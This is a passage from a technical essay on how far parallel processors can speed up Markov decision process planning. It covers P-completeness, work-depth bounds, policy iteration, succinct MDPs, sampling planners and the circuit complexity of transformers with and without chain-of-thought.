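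This works where the circuit reduction fails because the verifier of Goldwasser and colleagues checks a whole layer of the circuit at once. In the circuit's MDP, each coin toss examines only one of two gates, so the chance of exposing a false circuit can halve at every layer. The verifier instead treats the values in a layer as values of a polynomial and asks the prover for the polynomial's value at a random point. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of points, so a false claim about one layer almost always forces the prover into a false claim about the next. If a false claim escapes with probability at most 1 in 10,000 at each layer, it escapes over 1,000 layers with probability at most 10%.

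These MDPs are very large because a verifier with just 50 bits of memory has about $10^{15}$ possible memory contents. The translation therefore implies little about any particular problem of ordinary size.

### Where the line falls

The result extends to discounted costs with a few changes. The planner now incurs a cost of 1 every day forever after the verifier ends unconvinced, and $\gamma$ is set so that the effective horizon is 100 times the length $T$ of the conversation. Discounting before the first cost then reduces the total by at most 1%, since $\gamma^T \ge 1 - T/(100T) = 0.99$. The optimal cost is either 0 or at least 98% of the largest possible cost, $1/(1-\gamma)$. So near-optimal planning is P-hard for discounted problems if the effective horizon may be polynomial in the number of states.

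The problem remains P-hard when the effective horizon is at most $\sqrt{n}$, or even $n^{0.01}$, because adding unreachable states increases $n without changing anything else. Value iteration puts near-optimal planning in NC when the effective horizon is at most a fixed power of $\log n$. Neither argument covers horizons with growth rates between these two.

The derivation makes it unlikely that a general method exists whose parallel time grows only polylogarithmically with the effective horizon, as doubling achieves for planning without chance or without choice. But P-hardness doesn't show that the parallel time must be proportional to the effective horizon. A method whose number of rounds was the square root of the effective horizon would greatly improve on value iteration and would not imply that NC = P.

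### Very long horizons with discounting

The effective horizon can be much shorter than the full horizon. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with costs between 0 and 1, the optimal cost over $10^{30}$ days exceeds the optimal cost over 66 days by less than 0.01. A planner who accepts that error needs only 66 rounds. The sequential time for near-optimal planning therefore depends mainly on the effective horizon. The full horizon hardly matters once it exceeds a few effective horizons, and the number of states contributes only a logarithmic factor.

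Paul Tseng's 1990 algorithm is useful when the planner wants much greater accuracy. It applies when the costs and probabilities are the same every day. It starts on the last day and works backwards with Bellman's method until it finds a policy that is optimal for the infinite horizon. It then uses this policy for all earlier days and evaluates it by doubling, which takes about $\log H$ matrix multiplications for a horizon of $H$ days.

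In the pump example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the owner should carry on in every state on the last day and, on every earlier day, service the pump unless it is good. Because the policy is the same on all the earlier days, about 100 doublings cover a horizon of $10^{30}$ days once the last day has been calculated. In general, though, the backward phase can take as many rounds as the bound for exact answers allows. That number grows with the number of states, so the algorithm doesn't put exact planning in NC.

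The answer is exact if the infinite-horizon problem has only one optimal policy that ignores the date. Tseng points out that a planner can check this in polynomial time when $\gamma$ is bounded away from 1, and gives an example of what can go wrong when there is more than one such policy. There are two states, and in each one the planner can either move to the other state or let a fair coin choose between the two. The only cost comes at the end, and is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. A planner in the first state should move with one day left, toss the coin with two days left, and move again with three. The best decision keeps alternating, however long the horizon is. Over an infinite horizon the final cost never arrives, so every policy costs 0 and all of them are optimal. When several policies tie, the algorithm still gives an approximate answer, because discounting makes a distant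 final cost very small.

Without discounting, Tseng assumes instead that the process eventually reaches a cost-free end state under every stationary policy. The time this takes then serves as the effective horizon. If every state is at most $r$ moves from the end and every possible move has probability at least $\eta$, the process ends within $r$ steps with probability at least $\eta^r$. The running time grows with a power of $1/\eta^r$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $r = 10$, $1/\eta^r$ is ten billion, and Tseng concedes that the method is very slow even for moderate values of $r$ and $1/\eta$.

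## How much the standard planning algorithms gain from more processors

The 1987 P-completeness theorem doesn't rule out solving a planning problem almost a thousand times faster with a thousand processors. It only makes it unlikely that any method can reduce the time for exact planning to a power of $\log N$. The speedup a planner gets short of that depends on the algorithm, the hardware and the structure of the problem.

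### A million states

In an MDP with a million states, ten decisions in each state and ten possible next states for each decision, the full table of transition probabilities would have ten trillion entries. Nearly all of them would be zero, so the planner stores only the 100 million possible transitions. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, value iteration takes 917 rounds to get within 0.01 of the true values.

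In each round, the planner multiplies 100 million probabilities, which already include the discount factor, by the current values. It then does 100 million additions to get the expected cost of every decision and 9 million comparisons to find the lowest-cost decision in each state, for a total of 209 million operations. With unlimited processors, the multiplications take one step. Adding the eleven numbers for each decision in pairs takes four steps, and finding the smallest of the ten costs in each state takes another four, so a round has a depth of nine.

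Over 917 rounds, the work $W$ is about 192 billion operations and the depth $D$ is 8,253. Richard Brent proved in 1974 that $p$ processors can finish such a computation in at most $W/p + D$ steps. The computation can be divided into $D$ layers so that the operations within each layer don't depend on one another. A layer of $w$ operations takes at most $w/p + 1$ steps, where the extra 1 allows for a last step in which some processors are idle. Adding up the layers gives the bound.

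| Processors | Steps, at most | Speedup, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 192 million | 1,000 (rounded) |
| 1 million | 199,906 | 959,000 |
| 10 million | 27,418 | 7.0 million |
| 100 million | 10,170 | 18.8 million |

The speedup is almost proportional to the number of processors up to about a million. At 23 million processors, $W/p$ equals $D$, and beyond that most of the time is spent waiting for earlier results. With 100 million processors, one for each transition, every round takes exactly nine steps, slightly fewer than Brent's bound, and adding more processors doesn't reduce the time further.

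A longer effective horizon doesn't lower this ceiling on the speedup. At $\gamma = 0.999$, value iteration takes 11,508 rounds, so work and depth both grow by a factor of about 12.5 and their ratio stays at 23 million. But its shortest possible time rises from 8,253 steps to 103,572. Adding states raises the ceiling without changing the shortest possible time. With a billion states and the same number of decisions and transitions per state, a round still has a depth of nine, but a thousand times as many processors can share it.

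### Amdahl's law and memory

These figures assume that the program runs everything in parallel that it can. In 1967, Gene Amdahl pointed out how expensive it is to leave even a small part on one processor. If a fraction $s$ of the single-processor running time stays sequential, then the speedup with $p$ processors is at most

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/p},$$

which never exceeds $1/s$.

Suppose that after each round a single processor checks whether the values have settled. It subtracts the old value from the new one in every state and tracks the largest change, which takes about two million operations. This is less than 1% of the work in the round, yet it limits the speedup to about 106, and a thousand processors achieve a speedup of only 95. If the processors instead find the largest change by comparing changes in pairs, in parallel, the check takes 21 steps instead of two million. That is still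 more than the nine steps of the round itself, so it makes sense to run the check only occasionally or to fix the number of rounds in advance.

Amdahl's law gives the same speedup ceiling of 23 million for the parallel version, because the unavoidable sequential fraction is $D/W$, about 4 in 100 million.

On real hardware, memory usually becomes the bottleneck much earlier. If storing each transition's next state and probability takes 12 bytes, the planner has to read 1.2 gigabytes in every round. A graphics processor (GPU) that performs 30 trillion operations per second and reads 3 terabytes per second needs about 7 microseconds for the arithmetic but 400 microseconds for the reading, so doubling its arithmetic units would save almost no time. Splitting the states among several machines gives each one less to read, but they have to exchange updated values after every round.

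*Accelerated Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithms on Discrete States* (2025) compares a GPU with an ordinary processor on a related task, sampling from Markov chains. Sampling doesn't involve comparing decisions, but like the planning algorithms it consists of many rounds of updates that processors can share. With 65,536 states, the GPU completed an iteration 17 to 52 times faster than the ordinary processor, with larger speedups for larger samples. With 512 states, it ranged from less than half as fast to three times as fast. At that size, the GPU took 11 to 12 milliseconds per iteration regardless of sample size, because most of the time went to fixed overheads such as launching each piece of GPU code and synchronising with the main processor.

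A planner would incur such delays in every round. At 12 milliseconds per round, 917 rounds take 11 seconds, even for an MDP as small as the pump. GPUs therefore suit problems with many states and a short effective horizon much better than small problems with a long one.

A better algorithm can speed up planning as much as better hardware can. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares a variant of value iteration that guesses values with three other variants. On one group of benchmark problems, the guessing variant had median speedups of 10, 3 and 4 over the others, without additional processors. On another group, it was slower by median factors between 1.07 and 2.13.

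### Three algorithms compared

Value iteration has cheap rounds but may need many of them. Policy iteration and linear programming usually need far fewer rounds, but each one is much more expensive. For the MDP with a million states, the rough figures are:

| Method | Operations per round | Depth per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | $2 \times 10^8$ | 9 | 917 |
| Policy iteration | $10^{18}$ | 3 million | at most 917, usually far fewer |
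| Interior-point method | $10^{18}$ | 3 million | usually 20 to 100 |

In each round, policy iteration evaluates the current policy and then switches every state to the decision that looks best given the result. The switching takes no longer than a round of value iteration. The evaluation requires solving a million equations, and if the planner does this by elimination, it clears a million columns one after another, each with a division, a multiplication and a subtraction. Solvers that exploit the zeros in the table can often do much better than the figures above. Doubling has a depth of only about 210 here, but it takes more than $10^{19}$ operations, so the low depth only helps a planner with enough processors to do that work. With 100 million processors, doubling takes over 100 billion steps, compared with 8,253 for all of value iteration.

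In theory, faster matrix multiplication reduces the work of exact policy evaluation. Littman and colleagues mention evaluating a policy in about $n^{2.376}$ operations, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. For a million states, the lower exponent would reduce the number of operations roughly sixfold, ignoring constant factors, which can be very large in such methods.

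In practice, planners often evaluate the policy only approximately. Littman and colleagues describe Martin Puterman and Moon Chirl Shin's modified policy iteration, which replaces exact evaluation with something close to value iteration under a fixed policy. Each round under a fixed policy evaluates one decision per state instead of ten, so it takes 20 million operations and has a depth of five. Twenty such rounds and one full round take 609 million operations, compared with 4.4 billion for 21 full rounds.

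Interior-point methods solve the linear program for the MDP, which here has a million variables and ten million constraints. They start from a point that strictly satisfies every constraint and move through the interior of the feasible region towards the optimum. Finding the direction of each move requires solving a system of about a million linear equations. The processors can share the work of solving one system, but they can't set up the next one until the move is computed, because the new coefficients depend on the point where it ends.

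In 1988, James Renegar proved a bound on the number of moves an interior-point method needs. The bound grows like the square root of the number of constraints, multiplied by the number of digits of accuracy. The square root is about 3,200 here, so the bound is far above the usual 20 to 100 moves, but it depends only slightly on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.999999$, value iteration may need 18 million rounds, while the interior-point bound is on the order of 100,000. Linear programming can therefore need fewer sequential rounds when the effective horizon is extremely long, although each round takes far more computation.

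The number of digits matters in the worst case. *Interior point methods are not worse than simplex* describes a method whose bound on iterations doesn't depend on the number of digits, but the bound grows like $2^n n^{1.5} \log n$ for $n$ variables. Xavier Allamigeon and colleagues had already constructed linear programs on which every interior-point method of the usual path-following kind takes exponentially many iterations.

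### Updating every state at once

Policy iteration seems well suited to parallel machines because it can change the decision in every state at once, and this works well at a fixed discount factor. Littman and colleagues show that policy iteration never converges more slowly than value iteration, which gives the limit of 917 rounds. They contrast it with a version that changes the decision in only one state per round, always the lowest-numbered state where an improvement is possible. In an example by Mary Melekopoglou and Anne Condon, this version goes through $2^{N/2-2}$ policies for $N$ states. With 44 states, that is about a million policies, even though the starting policy differs from the optimal one in just one state.

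Changing the decision in every state at once can be the worse choice when the discount factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) constructs deterministic MDPs, with at most two decisions per state, on which policy iteration takes exponentially many rounds. The decisions in certain states encode a binary number, and policy iteration keeps adding one to it. By the paper's formula, a 20-digit binary number takes 2,369 states, and policy iteration needs about a million rounds to count through its values.

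Each state switches to the decision that would be best if no other state changed, but the others change at the same time. An alternative, Dantzig's rule, makes only the switch with the largest improvement across all states, then evaluates the policy again. Ian Post and Yinyu Ye proved that this takes polynomially many rounds on deterministic discounted MDPs, whatever the discount factor. So on these problems, making one change at a time can be exponentially faster than making them all at once.

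The construction relies on an effective horizon of more than $4^N$ steps, so it has little bearing on a factory with $\gamma = 0.99$. It also doesn't show that the problems are hard to parallelise, since they involve no chance and doubling solves them quickly. The number of rounds depends on the algorithm, so a planner with many processors may do better with something other than policy iteration.

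### How large a speedup is possible

Computer scientists have tried to measure the partial speedups that the distinction between NC and P-complete ignores. In 1986, Jeffrey Vitter and Roger Simons showed that some P-complete problems allow a speedup proportional to the number of processors, as long as the inputs are dense. One of them is the circuit value problem without NOT gates, where a gate may have many inputs. For a circuit with $V$ gates and $E$ wires, their method takes about

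$$\frac{E}{p} + V \log p$$

steps on $p$ processors. It goes through the gates in order and lets all the processors share the work of combining each gate's inputs. With 10,000 gates, 10 million wires and 100 processors, this comes to about 166,000 steps instead of 10 million, a speedup of about 60 if we ignore constant factors.

The same idea works for an MDP that never revisits a state. The processors handle the states one at a time, starting from the end, and divide the work of computing each state's sums. If every decision has thousands of possible next states, a planner can keep most of a hundred processors busy, but with only two possible next states, as in the circuit reduction, each state has almost no work to divide.

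In 1990, Clyde Kruskal, Larry Rudolph and Marc Snir proposed a more general standard, under which a parallel algorithm must reduce a sequential running time of $t$ to at most $t^c$ for some $c < 1$, while doing at most a constant factor more work than the sequential algorithm. A P-complete problem can have an algorithm that meets this standard, while a fast NC algorithm can fail because it does too much work. For example, doubling solves planning without chance in polylogarithmic time, but with 1,000 states it can do about a thousand times as much work as Bellman's method.

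The speedup from adding processors depends on which sequential algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose an MDP encodes a chain of 1,000 gates, each of which takes the previous gate's output as input. Bellman's method updates every state in each of 1,000 rounds, so a thousand processors speed it up almost a thousandfold. But a single processor that goes through the gates in order needs only 1,000 updates in total, so Bellman's method on a thousand processors is no faster than this sequential algorithm.

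In 1994, Anne Condon introduced strict P-completeness to identify how much speedup such problems allow. An important example is evaluating a "square" circuit, which has as many layers as gates per layer. A square circuit of $M$ gates has about $\sqrt{M}$ layers, so evaluating it layer by layer takes about $\sqrt{M}$ steps. Condon showed that if a parallel method could do this in $M^{0.45}$ steps, or with any other exponent below ½, every polynomial-time program would have a polynomial speedup.

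As in Ladner's proof, a program that runs for $t$ steps becomes a roughly square circuit with about $t^2$ gates. Evaluating the circuit in $(t^2)^{0.45} = t^{0.9}$ steps would be faster than running the program. Ladner's translation starts from a Turing machine, which may be polynomially slower than an ordinary computer, and that slowdown could cancel the gain. Condon's translation therefore starts from a machine that can access any memory cell directly.

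This limit also applies to planning, because the reduction from circuits turns a square circuit into an MDP whose horizon $T$ is about the number of layers. A parallel method that found exact optimal costs in about $T^{0.9}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, would therefore give a polynomial speedup for every polynomial-time program. Bellman's method takes about $T$ rounds, so it probably can't be improved much for exact answers on the hardest MDPs.

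This conclusion needs a stronger assumption than NC ≠ P. Every program in P might have a parallel version that takes $t^{0.9}$ steps, even if most have none that takes polylogarithmic time. The limit also doesn't carry over to approximate planning, because the translation from interactive proofs makes the problem polynomially larger, which could cancel out a modest speedup.

### The strongly polynomial algorithm of 2026

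The linear programming algorithm that OpenAI released on November 24 affects the total amount of work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the algorithm needs no random numbers and answers the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems. The key claims have proofs in Lean.

Researchers had previously solved only special cases. In *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs...*, Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2025) covered linear programs with at most two variables per constraint. This includes planning without chance, because a decision that leads from state $i$ to state $j$ gives the constraint $v_i \le c + \gamma v_j$. If a decision can lead to two different states, its constraint may involve three variables. In February 2026, Natura still described the general problem as open in *Circuit Diameter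 of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*.

Strongly polynomial algorithms already existed for discounted MDPs with a fixed discount factor. Zhong and Ye trace them to an interior-point method that Ye published in 2005. But the bounds grow with the effective horizon, so they don't guarantee strongly polynomial time when $\gamma$ is part of the input and may be extremely close to 1. The new algorithm removes this restriction. It is the "clean" algorithm that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis called for, at least if "clean" means strongly polynomial.

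Exact planning can be done with a number of arithmetic operations bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and decisions alone. A chain of dependent operations can't be longer than the total number of operations, so the same bound applies to arithmetic depth. NC requires polylogarithmic depth, so this polynomial bound doesn't bring exact planning into NC.

OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, released on the same day, concerns another sequential method, the simplex method, which solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible region. Huiberts explains that the disproof means even the shortest route along the edges is, on some linear programs, too long for any such method to run in polynomial time. The linear programs for discounted MDPs don't have this problem. In one standard form, each corner corresponds to a policy, and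 a move along an edge changes the decision in one state. Switching the states one by one to their optimal decisions therefore reaches the optimal policy in at most $n$ moves, but the difficulty is finding out which switches to make.

A polynomial bound can also be far too large to be useful. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games...* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) adapts a search procedure from OpenAI to games that include MDPs with few chance states. The procedure proposes a number for every state, checks whether an update would raise or lower each one, and uses the results to choose the next proposal. Processors can check all the states together, but the proposals have to come one after another. For $d$ states, the adapted procedure's bound on the number of proposals grows like $d^{60}$, which is $10^{60}$ for ten states.

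## Problems with too many states to list

The 1987 theorem measures time and processors against the size of the full table of transition probabilities. In many planning problems the table is far too large to write down, so the planner works from a short description instead.

### A hundred machines

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) gives a classic example in which an administrator looks after $n$ machines, each of which is either working or failed. Suppose that there are 100 machines, that the administrator can reboot one machine a day or none, and that each day costs the fraction of machines that are down. A state specifies which machines are working, so there are $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$. With 101 decisions, the full table has

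$$2^{100} \times 2^{100} \times 101 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{62}$$

entries.

The problem's description fits on a few pages. If each machine's chance of working tomorrow depends only on whether it and one neighbour are working today, four probabilities describe the machine, and a fifth covers what happens after a reboot. The 100 machines therefore need 500 numbers. The probability of going from one state to another is the product of 100 factors, one for each machine.

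An MDP given by variables and rules like these is called succinct, while one given by its full table is called explicit. Liberatore (2004) notes that the size of the explicit form is always exponential in the number of variables. Adding one machine adds five numbers to the succinct description but roughly quadruples the size of the table.

The variables need not change independently. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* gives an example in which the planner can dig a moat or try to build a sand castle. An attempt at the castle succeeds with probability ½ if there is a moat and ¼ if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys an existing moat half the time. The moat's new value therefore depends on the castle's new value. A program can still generate the next state quickly by working through the variables in order and tossing one biased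 coin for each.

The policy needs a decision for each of the $10^{30}$ states, so it is as large as the list of states. For such a problem, a planner can usually do no more than find a good decision for the current state, then plan again the next day.

### How much harder planning becomes

A program can always solve a succinctly described MDP by writing out the full table and solving the explicit MDP, but this takes time exponential in the length of the description. Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan can reach a goal with sufficient probability is EXPTIME-complete for succinct descriptions. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that a concise description usually raises the complexity exponentially, for example from polynomial to exponential time.

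The circuit reduction shows why succinct MDPs are hard. Ladner's translation turns a program that runs for $2^{50}$ steps, about $10^{15}$, into a circuit with $2^{50}$ rows and $2^{51}$ columns of identical blocks. The circuit has too many gates to list, but 108 bits are enough to identify any one of them: 50 for the row, 51 for the column, 6 for the gate within its block, and 1 to distinguish the gate from the twin added to remove NOT gates. These bits can serve as the variables of a succinct MDP. The planner walks backwards through the circuit as before, and the rules for each move only have to subtract one from the row number and change the column number by at most one. The planner can avoid all costs if and only if the program's answer is yes.

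EXPTIME-complete problems are provably outside P, so even a polynomial number of processors can't solve every succinct MDP in polynomial time. Unlike the conclusion from P-completeness, this doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. However, the added difficulty comes mainly from measuring time against a shorter input, not from a change in the planning itself. The same problems still take polynomial time in the size of the full table.

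The result also describes worst-case problem descriptions. If failures didn't spread and the administrator could reboot any number of machines at once, at a separate fee for each, the network would split into 100 two-state problems that 100 processors could solve in parallel.

Shorter horizons make the problem easier. Littman also showed that planning is PSPACE-complete when plans take only polynomially many steps. PSPACE, which lies between P and EXPTIME, contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

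Polynomial memory is enough because a program can compute a state's value recursively. It tries the decisions and possible next states one at a time, computes each next state's value the same way, and stores only the current chain of states and some running totals. For 100 machines and a horizon of 66 days, the chain takes 6,600 bits, but the program would take far too long to run in practice.

Such problems can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Suppose the planner and a coin take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and the planner receives a penalty of 1 if the final formula is false. The planner can be sure of avoiding the penalty if and only if it has a strategy that makes the formula true for every sequence of tosses. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

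When the discount factor and error tolerance are fixed, near-optimal planning is also possible in polynomial memory, because the planner can shorten the horizon.

Another way to make the problem easier is to consider only plans short enough to write down. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied plans that are fixed sequences of decisions, followed regardless of what happens along the way. Deciding whether a good enough plan of this kind exists is complete for the class $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, which lies inside PSPACE. Roughly, a program for such a problem guesses a plan and then checks whether its probability of success exceeds a threshold. The best fixed sequence can do much worse than a plan that adapts to what happens.

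### Exponentially many processors

NC allows a polynomial number of processors. Suppose the administrator had exponentially many, one for each of the $1.6 \times 10^{62}$ entries in the table. That is about a trillion times the number of atoms in the Earth. One round of Bellman's method would take one step for the multiplications, 101 for adding the results in pairs and 7 for finding the cheapest decision. Over 66 days, the total would be about 7,200 steps. Exponentially many processors would therefore, in principle, make planning over a short horizon fast.

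This is an instance of the parallel computation thesis, which Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer proposed in 1976. According to the thesis, the time a parallel machine needs is polynomially related to the memory a sequential machine needs, provided that the number of processors is at most exponential in the parallel time. Steven Fortune and James Wyllie proved in 1978 that the problems a parallel random-access machine can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE.

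The doubling method for programs with logarithmic memory also works for a program with $S$ bits of memory. It needs about $2^S$ processors, one for each configuration, and about $S$ doublings.

Conversely, a program can evaluate a circuit of depth $d$ by starting at the output and following one wire at a time. It stores only its current route and the values it still needs along that route, which takes a small multiple of $d$ bits. The program recomputes a gate's value whenever it needs that value again, so the evaluation may take $2^d$ steps.

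Parallelism probably helps much less with succinct MDPs that have no limit on the horizon. By the thesis, if exponentially many processors could solve them in polynomial time, a sequential program could solve them in polynomial memory. Since the problem is EXPTIME-complete, EXPTIME would then equal PSPACE, and most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ.

This is the question of NC versus P on an exponentially larger scale. If NC equalled P, an explicit MDP with a table of $N$ entries could be solved in a number of parallel steps polynomial in $\log N$. For the 100 machines, $\log_2 N$ is about 207, so the time would be polynomial in the length of the succinct description, using exponentially many processors. The same would hold for every succinct MDP, so NC = P implies EXPTIME = PSPACE. A proof that EXPTIME and PSPACE differ would therefore also prove that NC and P differ.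 The claim that even exponentially many processors cannot solve succinct MDPs in polynomial time needs a stronger assumption than the claim that planning with a full table is inherently sequential.

Programs can sometimes save a lot of memory by running longer. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a 2026 proof that a program running for $T$ steps on a one-tape Turing machine needs only about $T^{2/5}$ memory. For $10^{30}$ steps, that is about $10^{12}$ cells. For EXPTIME to equal PSPACE, the memory would have to shrink to a power of $\log T$, and $\log_2 10^{30}$ is only about 100.

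### A small table with a long horizon

An explicit MDP can also describe a huge problem if its horizon is long. Over $10^{30}$ days, the pump has three states but $3 \times 10^{30}$ combinations of state and day. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis noted in 1987 that Bellman's method solves such problems in exponential time when the input gives the horizon in binary. The best known lower bound was P-hardness until 2018, when Balaji and colleagues proved that solving them is EXPTIME-complete.

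The theorem shows that polynomial memory is not enough unless EXPTIME equals PSPACE. Before the theorem, it seemed possible that polynomial memory would be enough, because if optimal policies always had a simple structure, a program could try all the simple policies, evaluate each one in polynomial memory and keep the best.

The construction with 108 variables doesn't work here because each row of its circuit holds an exponentially long tape, while the explicit MDP has only its original few states on each day. Balaji and colleagues instead store the tape in the digits of the values, which can grow exponentially long.

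The proof starts from an exponential-time Turing machine and encodes the parts of its tape as whole numbers. Appending a symbol to a part is then simple arithmetic. In decimal, for example, appending 7 to 352 gives $10 \cdot 352 + 7 = 3527$. This turns the machine into a program that only adds, subtracts and compares numbers.

The next step is to replace the program with a single function that performs one step each time it is applied. The function has no "if" instruction, so it uses expressions such as

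$$\max\big(0,\; x + \min(0,\, a-b)\big).$$

This equals $x$ if $a \ge b$ and 0 otherwise, provided that $a$ and $b$ differ by at least $x$. With $x = 5$, $a = 20$ and $b = 12$, it gives 5, and swapping $a$ and $b$ gives 0. Much of the construction ensures that the numbers being compared always differ by enough. A further change removes the subtractions, leaving only additions and maximums.

Such a function translates directly into an MDP. Each number becomes a state, each maximum a decision and each sum a fair coin toss. Take the rules

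$$x \leftarrow \max(x+y,\; y+y), \qquad y \leftarrow x+x,$$

applied at the same time, starting with $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. In the MDP, a planner in state $x$ can either let a coin choose between $x$ and $y$ or move straight to $y$. A planner in $y$ has to move to $x$. The planner pays 1 at the end unless it is in $y$, so it maximises the probability of being there after exactly $t$ days.

| Days $t$ | $x$ | $y$ | Best probability from $x$ | Best probability from $y$ | Best first decision in $x$ |
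|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | move |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | ½ | 1 | coin |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 | ½ | move |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | ¾ | 1 | coin |

Each probability is the corresponding number divided by $2^t$, because averaging two numbers means adding them and halving the sum. In the full construction, the best first decision therefore depends on which of two numbers is larger after exponentially many steps, and comparing them shows whether the original machine has halted.

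Balaji and colleagues left open the exact complexity of asking whether some policy has an expected cost below a given bound.

### Planning by sampling

For the 100 machines, even one round of Bellman's method is infeasible. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) presents a planner that avoids the table. It needs only a simulator, which takes a state and a decision and returns the cost and a random next state. A succinct description is enough to build the simulator, since a program can generate the next state by tossing a coin for each variable.

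From the current state, the planner tries each of the $k$ decisions $C$ times in the simulator. It does the same from each of the $kC$ resulting states, and continues until it has looked $H$ days ahead. It then works backwards through this tree. For each decision it averages the results of the $C$ samples, and in each state it takes the decision with the lowest estimated cost. The work is proportional to

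$$(kC)^H,$$

which doesn't depend on the number of states. A few samples describe the distribution of next states very poorly, but the planner needs only the average cost that follows.

If the administrator draws 10 samples for each of the 101 decisions, every state in the tree has 1,010 branches. Looking three days ahead takes about a billion simulated transitions in the last layer, and looking six days ahead takes about $10^{18}$. Separate processors can simulate the branches because they don't depend on one another until the planner combines their results.

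With enough processors, each day of lookahead adds about 14 parallel steps: one to simulate the machines, six to average the samples and add today's cost, and seven to compare the decisions. Three days take about 42 steps and six take about 84, because the planner can't simulate a day without the state in which the previous day ended. If the hardware is already fully used, looking one more day ahead in roughly the same time takes about a thousand times as many processors.

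A single processor could instead explore the six-day tree one branch at a time. It would store only six or seven states and a few running totals, but it would need at least $10^{18}$ steps. This is the same exchange of time for memory as in the parallel computation thesis.

Ten samples per decision give no useful guarantee. For costs between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues guarantee a policy within 0.1 of optimal with a lookahead of 9 days and about 34 million samples per decision. The tree then has around $10^{86}$ leaves, far more than the number of entries in the full table for 100 machines. The method has an advantage only for larger networks. With the same number of possible decisions, the bound is the same for a thousand machines, whose table would have more than $10^{600}$ entries.

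Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the work. Discounting makes errors deep in the tree matter less, so the planner can draw fewer samples there, which reduces the running time to about its square root. The planner can also merge branches that reach the same state on the same day, but processors working on different branches would then have to compare their results.

They also prove that exponential growth is unavoidable for a planner that knows the MDP only through a simulator. In their example, the planner goes left or right at each of $H$ forks, and only one of the $2^H$ endpoints is good. Since nothing along the way indicates which one, finding it takes on the order of $2^H$ calls to the simulator. This bound applies to the total work rather than the parallel time. With $2^H$ processors, each could follow a different route and reach its endpoint in $H$ steps.

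## What a neural network of fixed depth can compute about a plan

The sampling planner starts from scratch in every state it reaches. A neural network can instead learn a policy in advance and produce each decision in one pass through a fixed number of layers. The number of sequential stages in a pass doesn't grow with the input, which makes the pass fast but also prevents it from carrying out a long chain of dependent operations.

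### One pass of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each one. In every layer, the network updates each token's list with a weighted average of the lists at other positions (attention), then applies a small fixed calculation. It updates all positions at once, so a model with 96 layers processes 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential stages.

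Each average is a sum over all the tokens, and adding $n$ numbers with two-input gates takes a depth of about $\log n$. Majority gates, which output true if more than half of their inputs are true, can add them in constant depth. For example, a majority gate whose inputs are ten ordinary bits and five bits that are always true tests whether at least three of the ten are true. A circuit can run such a test for every possible count in parallel and determine the total from the results.

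The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of majority, AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in constant depth and polynomial size, where each gate may have any number of inputs. These circuits can multiply, divide and, at limited precision, compute the exponentials that attention uses for its weights. A constant-depth circuit can therefore compute each layer of the network, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits keeps the total depth constant. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that one pass of a transformer stays in TC0 if the number of layers and the precision are fixed and the width is polynomial.

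TC0 lies inside NC, because a circuit of two-input gates with depth about $\log n$ can replace a majority gate, and it is probably smaller than NC. One problem that is in NC but probably not in TC0 is finding where a plan of $n$ moves leads from each of five rooms, when no move leads from two different rooms to the same room. The pairing method gives the answer in $\log_2 n$ rounds, but nobody knows how to find it in constant depth without an enormous table. Liu and colleagues use an equivalent problem, combining rearrangements of five objects, as an example of what a transformer can't do in one pass.

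If each layer could combine neighbouring pairs of moves, 15 layers would be enough for 32,768 moves, so this example is not much of an obstacle in practice. P-complete problems are harder because no known method shortens the chain of operations to anything like $\log n$, so a network with 96 layers probably can't evaluate every circuit that is 10,000 gates deep.

### Writing down intermediate results

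A language model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to its input before the next pass through the network. Liu and colleagues calculate that generating 32,768 tokens with a 96-layer network takes 3,145,728 sequential stages. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model uses extra passes to generate intermediate results before its answer.

A transformer that generates intermediate tokens can evaluate a logic circuit by writing the value of one gate per token. To compute each value, it looks up two earlier ones and applies "and" or "or", which a fixed number of layers can do. A circuit of 10,000 gates then takes about 10,000 tokens, however deep it is. Since the circuit value problem is P-complete, a transformer that generates polynomially many tokens can solve every problem in P, including planning with an explicit MDP. It can't go beyond P, because an ordinary computer can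 run polynomially many passes in polynomial time. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

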